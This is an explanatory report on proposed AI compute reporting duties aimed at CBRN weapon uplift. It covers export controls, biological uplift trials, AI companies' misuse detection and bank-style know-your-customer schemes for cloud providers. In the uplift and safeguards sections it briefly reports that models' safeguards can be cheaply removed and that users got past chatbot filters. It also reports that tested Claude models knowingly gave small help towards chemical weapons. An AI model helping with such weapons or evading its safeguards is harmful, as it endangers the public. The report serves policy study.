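# Reporting duties for AI compute users whose work could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

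## What a compute reporting duty is

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A compute reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a government who is buying, renting or using a large amount of it. People have proposed such duties partly because AI might help people without specialist training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A duty aimed at this risk could require customers who rent computing power for AI to report work that could help a non-expert make such a weapon, or require the companies that rent it out to report those customers. Most of the legal material on this subject is American, because the main proposals come from the United States and most large cloud providers are there.

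### Compute and the companies that rent it out

Training a model means using data to adjust the numbers inside it (its weights) until its outputs improve. Running a model means using it after training, for instance to answer a question or propose a protein. Developers do the heaviest training once per model, and then they or their customers run it as often as they like.

Regulators usually measure training in operations, meaning single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set a provisional reporting line at 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. (President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling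 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, but later proposals kept much of its vocabulary.)

These figures are total numbers of operations. They are easy to confuse with the order's threshold for computing clusters, which was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and 10^23 in under 17 minutes. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

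Most proposals count only the compute used to train models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), the best-known early design for a cloud reporting scheme, left the running of models out of scope. But the compute used to run a model also affects what it can do. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set models a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. None finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Although the test covered hacking rather than biology, it suggests that a duty confined to training would miss some of what makes a model useful.

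Few developers own all the machines they need, so they rent from a cloud provider, a company that offers processors, storage and networks over the internet. Egan and Heim put the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 55 million, and argue that the expense makes it impractical for most developers to build their own data centres. The term for these rented services in American rules is infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The US Commerce Department defined it in a rule proposed in January 2024, and the text is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Under that definition, the customer can install and run its own choice of software, including the operating system, while the provider typically keeps control of the hardware. The definition covers both parts of shared machines and whole physical servers,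 and it includes free trials.

This division of labour largely determines what a provider could report. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, as Egan and Heim point out, and chip-hours can be converted into an approximate number of operations. But the provider doesn't necessarily know what the customer is computing, because the software belongs to the customer. It can cut off access at any moment, whereas a chip seller can't recall a chip that has already gone abroad.

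### Who might have to report

A compute reporting duty could fall on the chip seller, the cloud provider, the cloud customer or the model developer, and each has different information.

A chip seller knows who bought the hardware and how much of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, already collects reports at this level. Under BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* rules, factories that make certain advanced chips must report every quarter on the chip designers they supply and attach a "know your customer" form. Its 21 yes-or-no questions include whether the company lacks a website, whether its phone number and address are in different countries, and whether the order is too large for a firm of its size. The form doesn't ask what an AI model trained on the chips might be able to do, and a chip factory probably couldn't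 answer that question.

The cloud provider is closer to the work, because the relationship with the customer continues for as long as the computing does. Its knowledge is still mostly commercial. The customer knows the purpose of the work, which no other party can know for certain, but a customer planning an attack has every reason to lie or stay silent. A self-reporting duty would therefore mostly bring in reports from honest customers. (It could still help indirectly, if failing to report were itself an offence that investigators could prove.)

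The developer knows the model, can test what it does and can give the results to the government. The 2023 order placed its main reporting duty on developers. The developer is often also the cloud customer, but not always. A large technology firm may train a model in its own data centres, and a university laboratory may rent chips only to run a model that somebody else released.

The non-expert may not be any of these people, since someone who only types questions into a finished chatbot has not bought chips, rented servers or trained a model. A report about compute would concern that person only indirectly, because the government would learn from it that a model able to help them exists or will soon exist.

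### How export controls work

Proposals for compute reporting borrow heavily from export control, the law on what companies may send abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules for most commercial goods, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The main authority for the EAR is now the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists among the statutes behind the system. Much of what the EAR cover is "dual-use", which BIS's *General Information* defines as having civil uses as well as uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. An "item" under the EAR can be a physical good, software or technology.

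An item usually needs an export licence because it is on a list. The Commerce Control List describes controlled items by their technical parameters, and an exporter checks the product against the list and the destination against a country chart. BIS notes that only a relatively small percentage of exports need a licence application. It also defends the list's great length because "precise, objective criteria" let companies work out for themselves how the rules apply, while vaguer criteria would make them depend on officials' rulings.

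An end-use control, by contrast, can apply to an item that isn't on any list. Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. No exceptions apply, and BIS will refuse the licence if the export would make a material contribution to such a weapon. BIS has parallel controls for nuclear and missile uses.

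The rule's scope depends on the word "know", which the EAR defines to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS tells exporters they may rely on what a customer says unless there is a "red flag", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. In that case they must inquire, and if their doubts remain, they should either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, normally as a licence application.

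BIS's *Records to be retained* requires exporters to keep contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records, and BIS's *Period of retention* sets the time at five years. Exporters also make routine electronic filings for many shipments, as BIS's *Steps regarding Electronic Export Information (EEI) requirements, Destination Control Statements, and recordkeeping* explains, and there is a standard code for shipments that need no licence. Some goods require a special report as well. For example, a company that ships a high-performance computer to certain countries must send BIS the end user's name and address and the machine's serial numbers by the end of the following month.

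### Reports and licences

Under a reporting duty, a transaction is lawful without an official's permission, and the government may learn of it beforehand or weeks later. The sale goes ahead even if no official acts on the report. A licensing rule forbids the transaction until an official permits it, so official inaction blocks the sale.

A licensing system needs a standard for refusing applications and enough staff to approve the rest quickly. A reporting duty can use a looser standard, because a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken refusal, but it achieves little unless someone reads the reports and has a separate legal power to act on them. Licensing also needs its own legal authority, because a law that lets an agency collect information from industry does not by itself let the agency forbid a sale.

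Export rules often combine reporting with licensing. BIS has granted a general licence for some advanced transistor technology, so companies don't need to apply individually, but they must file a yearly report naming everyone involved in the collaboration. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) instead makes the report part of the application. It allows case-by-case review of licences for certain AI chips going to China and Macau. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe the buyer's checks on its customers and list any intended remote cloud users with ties to eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

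This is probably why proposals for "export-control style" reporting so often blur the line between reporting and licensing. They take customer checks, record-keeping and reports from export law, where these mostly exist to support licensing decisions, and leave it unclear whether a licence would also be required. Egan and Heim explicitly propose that providers both report high-risk customers and deny access to "entities of concern". Those are separate powers. A provider that only has to report can keep serving the customer while officials investigate, and doing so may even help them. If it must deny access, somebody has to decide who is refused, on what evidence, and how a wrongly refused customer can appeal.

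Other American measures have not required licences. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the planned reports as an extension of the agency's long-standing surveys of defence industries. Developers would have had to give the government information but would not have needed its permission to train models. President Trump's order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires neither reports nor a licence, and sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government certain models before release. The Congressional Research Service describes this as "stopping short of formal licensing". Models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, not their relevance to weapons of mass destruction.

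### The CBRN clause

The wording that links compute reporting to weapons comes from the 2023 order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Two of the definition's three examples of such tasks concern cyberattacks and escape from human control. The other is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The Commerce Department copied this clause into its January 2024 cloud proposal, as AGORA's text shows.

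The word *substantially* has no unit or baseline. Researchers call the underlying quantity uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI system than with other means, such as the internet. Suppose a model raised a beginner's chance of completing some step from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. That is a tenfold increase, but also a rise of less than one percentage point. Both descriptions are accurate, and the order gives no way to choose between them.

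*Non-experts* is just as vague. It could mean someone with no scientific training, a biology graduate who has never handled a dangerous virus, or an accomplished chemist who is new to biology. A model might help the graduate a great deal but not help the complete beginner at all, because the beginner can't follow its instructions. The order's drafters did not use the term consistently. In the Federal Register text, the requirement that companies report the results of their own safety tests refers to biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors", which would include a terrorist with a doctorate in microbiology.

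*Design, synthesize, acquire, or use* are very different activities. Design is largely intellectual work. Synthesis happens in a laboratory, and the word suits a chemical or a virus better than a nuclear device. Acquiring a weapon might take only money, contacts or theft, and no science, while using one means delivering it to a target. Because the drafters wrote "or", help with any one of the four seems to be enough, even if the person can't do the other three and never has a working weapon. A stricter reader could reply that help with one step hardly lowers the barrier "substantially" if the person still can't complete the rest. When BIS summarized the clause in 2024, it referred to lowering barriers for non-experts to "develop" these weapons, which drops "substantially" and replaces the four verbs with one. The shorter wording does no harm in a press release, but using it as the legal test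 would change which models count.

The definition depends on what a model can do, regardless of what the customer intends. A pharmaceutical company with excellent motives could train a model that meets it, and adding safeguards would not exempt the model, because the order disregards them. The definition also covers any model that "could be easily modified" to have the dangerous ability. Paul Scharre explains why in a 2023 note for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS): training a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but someone can train its safeguards away for a few hundred. The end-use control on chemical and biological weapons instead depends largely on what the exporter knows about the item's destination, and hardly at all on what the item can do.

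This makes the clause hard to apply to a purchase of compute. When a customer opens an account and orders chips, the model usually doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The provider would have to predict the model's abilities from a name, a payment method and a number of chip-hours. The 2023 order therefore used the operation count as a stand-in until the Commerce Department settled on a better measure. A provider can at least estimate that number, but it measures the size of a training run, not its danger. On Scharre's figures, stripping a model's safeguards would take very little compute, far below any threshold meant for frontier training.

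A biological AI model, meaning one trained mainly on DNA, RNA, protein or similar data, may have too few parameters and too narrow a range of uses to count as a "dual-use foundation model", the category whose definition contains the CBRN clause. The order's provisional threshold of 10^23 operations covered such models anyway, so a small one could trigger a report whether or not it would help a non-expert.

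## How much AI helps a non-expert towards a biological weapon

The CBRN clause rests on the idea that an AI model could supply much of what a non-expert lacks. For biological weapons, researchers have tested that idea with written questions and, in one large trial, with beginners in a laboratory. Their results vary widely depending on which part of the work they tested.

### Where AI could help

Developing and using a biological weapon involves roughly five stages: planning the attack, choosing a design (which may just mean copying an existing pathogen), acquiring materials and equipment, doing the laboratory work, and using the weapon. Planning and design depend mostly on information, so a chatbot could plausibly help with both. It can also explain what a laboratory needs, but it can't provide a sample or make a supplier accept an order, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen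 orders. Laboratory work requires practical skill as well as information, and researchers disagree most about this stage. Hardly any public research covers the last stage.

If a person has to get through every stage, the overall chance of success is the chances at each stage multiplied together. With invented numbers, if the chance is one in two at each of four stages and one in a hundred at the fifth, the overall chance is one in 1,600. An AI model that made the four easier stages certain would raise the overall chance sixteenfold, to one in a hundred, and the person would still almost certainly fail. A model that raised only the hardest stage to one in two would raise the overall chance to one in 32. Help with the hardest stage therefore matters most, and for a beginner that stage is probably the laboratory work.

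Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies have worried more about the earlier stages. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes several public chatbots that gave such experts detailed answers about obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the newspaper that one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm, and experts said that an attack would still take significant expertise. It's hard to count these exchanges as evidence of uplift, because they include no comparison with what a determined person could find by searching, and because Relman could tell a good answer from a bad one, which a beginner often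 can't.

### Tests on a computer

AI models already do better than most specialists on written questions. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the model was tested alone, so the score doesn't show how much it would help a novice, who has to know what to ask and whether to believe the reply.

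Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, therefore tested novices and models together. Participants worked at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others had access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them. The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions, and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a similar test about human pathogens. Novices with LLMs often came close to or exceeded human experts' scores.

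The headline figure from this study is that LLMs made novices 4.16 times more accurate. This seems to be an odds ratio, since its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio and 17 divided by 5 is only about 3.4. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, objects that 17% is a low level of competence, and that the only task to test dual-use abilities directly gave the noisiest results. The second objection is more serious, because noise on the task closest to misuse leaves the most important comparison uncertain. The low score is weaker evidence, since the test is very hard and experts sometimes do no better.

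### The laboratory trial of 2025

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran an eight-week trial starting in late June 2025 to test whether this kind of help carries over to physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or only short tasks.

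The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many had studied science but had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using LLMs, followed by 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

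The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three made up the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from a known genetic code.

The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do, which may be more than the public could have got from them.

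Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from LLMs cutting a novice's chances of completing the sequence by about three-quarters to LLMs multiplying them by about 2.6.

The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to give a much sharper answer. When planning it, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that LLMs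 made no difference.

Most of the smaller measures, however, favored the LLM group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The LLM group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

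Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result, but it uses far more of the data. The upper limit is probably the most useful number for policy. Even a 2.62-fold increase on the core sequence would only have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

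So far, people can only guess how much a given laboratory result would matter outside the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expect the risk of attacks to rise by less than the laboratory uplift.

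The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, did the tasks separately, and had a simpler DNA-assembly task. It was harder because they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help, limits that a patient attacker wouldn't face. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the companies whose models the participants used, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

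### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

People in the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their belief that the models were helping fell over the weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A natural explanation is that the work required tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily get from text. If a lack of this knowledge was the main obstacle, better chatbots would help beginners only slowly.

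Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of the biosecurity research group SecureBio, offer a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* SecureBio worked with the policy institute RAND to review the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and choose a suitable way to join them. That part requires reading sequences, which an LLM ought to be good at.

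In the original analysis, 60 people in the LLM group requested materials, and 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) ended up with the right product, which made inexperience look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. Notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

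Of the 60 participants, 48 failed, and 31 of those were following a plan that could not have worked whatever their skill. The 41% may slightly overstate how many would succeed with the right plan, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed anyway. Still, their analysis makes the trial less reassuring, because a company can improve the advice for everyone at once by releasing a better model, even though beginners will always need time to develop manual skill.

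The advice has improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and handle poorly written prompts much better. Every model in the trial is now more than a year old, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find greater uplift. That seems right, though 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

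Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weaker barrier than people think. They sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a protocol in order and on time in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

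The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, although the researchers had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence. The argument of Jia and colleagues also complicates the case for regulating AI on these grounds, because if beginners can learn the basic skills from videos, the danger is greater than many people assume but AI is responsible for less of it.

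### What AI companies have done

The companies acted before the laboratory evidence was available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models available from the first day of the trial, it switched on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. The deployment protections were narrowly aimed at stopping the model from helping with certain tasks related to CBRN weapons. Anthropic called the decision a precaution and cited the model's improving results on the company's own tests. It did not claim to have shown that the model could take a beginner all the way to a weapon.

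Google and OpenAI also say they are strengthening their safeguards, according to SFist. Its summary includes one expert's description of current protections as a "flimsy wooden fence". Researchers have sometimes got chatbots to give sensitive answers despite safeguards. A company can only filter requests to a model it runs itself. Scharre's figures suggest that once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards cheaply.

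Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes activity the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases were biological. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) lists their subjects: how viruses spread and evade immunity, bird flu in mammals, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two kinds of work on toxins.

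The users in all five cases were working scientists, not beginners, and Anthropic said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher from using the more capable models, so Claude helped mainly with data analysis and study design. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited, Business Standard reports. None of the biological cases involved the company's strongest models,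 the Fable and Mythos classes, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026).

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In a passage in The Western Journal's *Anthropic* (2026), the company says its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so their safeguards were mostly there to stop novices recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

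This is the best public evidence about who uses a leading chatbot for worrying biology, but the public can't check Anthropic's judgement, because the company chose the cases and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The sample is probably also skewed, because a scientist who drafts a grant application leaves a long and explicit record, whereas a beginner who asks a few vague questions may never attract attention. So the absence of novices from the five cases doesn't prove that no novice tried.

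The reaction outside the company was also mostly about experts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called for limiting access to such capable models to trusted researchers. He was worried about researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. A beginner working alone would presumably not qualify for access either, but Weber's proposal covers who may use a model, not who rents the chips.

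### Chatbots and biological AI models

Chatbots are most useful to people who don't know what to do next, because they can explain a method in plain language and suggest what might have gone wrong. Biological AI models mainly extend what trained scientists can do, because their output is of little use to anyone who can't interpret it or test it in a laboratory. Brian Hie of Stanford used one such model, Evo, to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He told The New York Times that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also produce new toxins.

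The fear is that chatbots might help many more people copy a known pathogen, and that biological AI models might help a few skilled people make something new. Reporting duties for the two kinds of system would therefore need different triggers.

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, are making this division less clear. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can already run some biological design work on their own, which lets people use biological AI models they couldn't have operated before. Experts benefit too, because an agent can test and refine far more designs than a person could alone. In the RAND assessment *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents can begin to use biological AI tools, and they recommend targeted testing of the agents'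 design abilities.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that an AI agent combined with biological tools may have abilities that don't show up when developers test either separately. That is a problem for any rule that classifies models one at a time. But the evidence is early and concerns design. A novice would still have to make what the agent designed, and the laboratory trial suggests that most would have trouble doing so.

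### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Nearly all the published uplift research is about biology. For chemical weapons, there is some evidence about whether models will help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in certain tests where the models operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". This is a failure of safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the help would have made a difference to a real attempt. An attacker would also need precursor chemicals, many of which governments control.

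There is even less evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons, and less reason to expect AI to have a large effect. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states guard closely and a private person has almost no way of making. A radiological weapon needs a strong radioactive source. An AI model might help someone plan a theft or deceive a supplier, but they would still need the material. Biological weapons are different because organisms reproduce, so a small starting amount can be enough.

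### What a compute duty would catch

The participants in the laboratory trial used chatbots on Chromebooks and smartphones, and none of them needed to rent a processor. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Even with a trillion-parameter model, that user would have needed roughly 3 × 10^18 operations, less than one thirty-thousandth of the 10^23 threshold that the 2023 order set for biological models. If a threshold counted use as well as training, it would have to be so low to cover one novice with a chatbot that it would also cover millions of other people.

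The cloud provider wouldn't know about this person anyway, because its customer is the AI company, which serves huge numbers of users from the same machines. One dangerous conversation adds nothing noticeable to the bill. The AI company can see the account and the text of the conversation, which is how Anthropic found its biological cases. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes a passage in which the company expects AI providers to keep gaining a view of real-world threats that even governments lack. If the aim is to find a novice who asks a chatbot for help, the evidence favours a reporting duty on the company that runs the chatbot.

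The scientists in Anthropic's cases also used Claude, so a report about rented chips wouldn't necessarily have covered their work either. The blocked grant application is a partial exception, because the request came through an intermediary platform that gave its users access to Claude from US infrastructure, despite Anthropic's regional restrictions. A cloud provider's customer check might have identified the platform, though probably not the scientists using it. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back under new identities.

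Some people of concern would rent computing power directly. They include groups training or adapting a biological AI model, who would mostly be experts, and people running a public model with its safeguards removed. The latter could include novices, but running a model for one person takes so little compute that the order would look like any small company's. AI agents might eventually let novices use biological AI models too, by renting servers and operating the models for them. The cloud provider would then have the novice's name and payment details, but a small, ordinary order would give it no reason to report the novice.

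## Bank reporting as the model, and the 2023 proposal to copy it for cloud providers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has amended several times, requires American banks to report some of their customers to the government, even though banks often can't tell where a customer's money came from. A drug dealer's cash deposit, for example, looks much like a restaurant owner's. Egan and Heim used the law as a model in October 2023, when they proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud providers. Critics of KYC rules for AI cite the same law as a reason not to adopt them.

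### What banks must do

US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, require a bank to identify each customer before opening an account by collecting a name, an address and an identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is a person. If an agent opens an account for somebody else, the bank must identify that other person, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for bank examiners. The bank keeps this information until five years after the account closes, according to BankersOnline's *CIP Form Record Retention*.

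A bank must also report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, whether or not anything seems wrong. Splitting the money between branches or accounts on the same day doesn't avoid the report, because the bank has to add the amounts together, according to the IRS (2026), the US tax agency.

A suspicious activity report does involve judgement. A bank files one when it suspects that a transaction is connected with a crime or is meant to evade the rules. The transaction must usually involve at least $5,000, or $2,000 for businesses such as money transmitters. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A Senate bill would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the suspicious activity thresholds to $10,000 for banks and $3,000 for businesses such as money transmitters,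 according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025).

Many banks ignored the reporting rules at first. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce them from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also became more evasive, and some broke large sums into deposits of less than $10,000. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

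The $10,000 figure has never risen with prices. It dates from a 1945 executive order, when it was worth about $180,000 in today's money, according to Nicholas Anthony's congressional testimony, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026). Anthony is a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Inflation has therefore brought transactions of lower real value under the law without a vote in Congress.

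### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply above a threshold measured in total operations. They suggested setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, so that it would cover only a handful of models. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a customer with that kind of budget could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, or raise it as society became better at handling the risks. Because developers keep using more compute, a fixed threshold would cover more customers every year, much as the $10,000 rule has done.

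The provider would have to check a customer before the customer crossed the threshold. It would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of directors and board members. It would also collect the birth date, nationality, home address and identification number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare this information with government registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for. If the customer planned to sublet the compute, the provider might have to investigate the subtenants too.

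After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as an order too large for the stated project or a pattern of use that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would also keep records of any compute above the threshold that it had supplied or refused.

A provider would report a customer over the threshold to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by officials. Under the cash rule for banks, crossing the threshold is enough to trigger a report. Egan and Heim suggest several possible factors for the profile: a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong links to a "country of concern", unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than a leading model normally needs. None of these factors is about biological or chemical work, so an American company with clear funding could train a model on virus data without matching any of them.

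Egan and Heim admit that their scheme would miss some specialized models that already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, because these models don't need massive amounts of compute. In their view, a threshold low enough to include every AI model would collect too much information to be useful, so they leave such risks to other safeguards. The scheme also doesn't cover running models, so it was unlikely to find a non-expert working on a weapon, even though they give that danger as one of their reasons for acting.

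A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with help from export-control officials, FinCEN and outside researchers. The unit could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the rules. Because of the banks' early record, Egan and Heim want substantial penalties for deliberate violations, and they suggest considering rewards for employees who report them.

The 2023 proposal also calls for other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers who value privacy might otherwise move to foreign providers. It estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run. American companies own most of them, but Europe has about a quarter of all data centres. An international body could set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banking. In January 2024, the Commerce Department took up part of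 the proposal in a draft rule on foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes the rule as an extension of a stalled cybersecurity measure.

### Limits of the scheme

In their appendix, Egan and Heim concede that a provider can't always tell in advance which customers will cross the threshold, because compute use adds up over a project and developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself. But they argue that an order this large requires thousands of scarce chips and costs tens of millions of dollars, so the provider's sales staff will usually have negotiated it. For less predictable customers, the provider could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use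 far less or far more compute than the threshold.

According to the appendix, confidentiality terms also stop providers from looking at a customer's work. Some providers sell a form of computing that makes looking technically impossible. The number of chip-hours and the way the chips are connected may help distinguish training a model from running one, but they reveal little about what the model is learning.

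A customer could also split a project among several providers, much as some bank customers split their deposits. Providers could detect this by exchanging information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, so Egan and Heim ask for official guidance.

Shell companies are a harder problem now than they were in 2023. The 2023 proposal suggested that a federal rule due to start in January 2024 could help by requiring companies to report their real owners. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider would have to identify their owners itself. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) warns that foreign entities might avoid reporting by forming an American company.

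### The Cato Institute's objections

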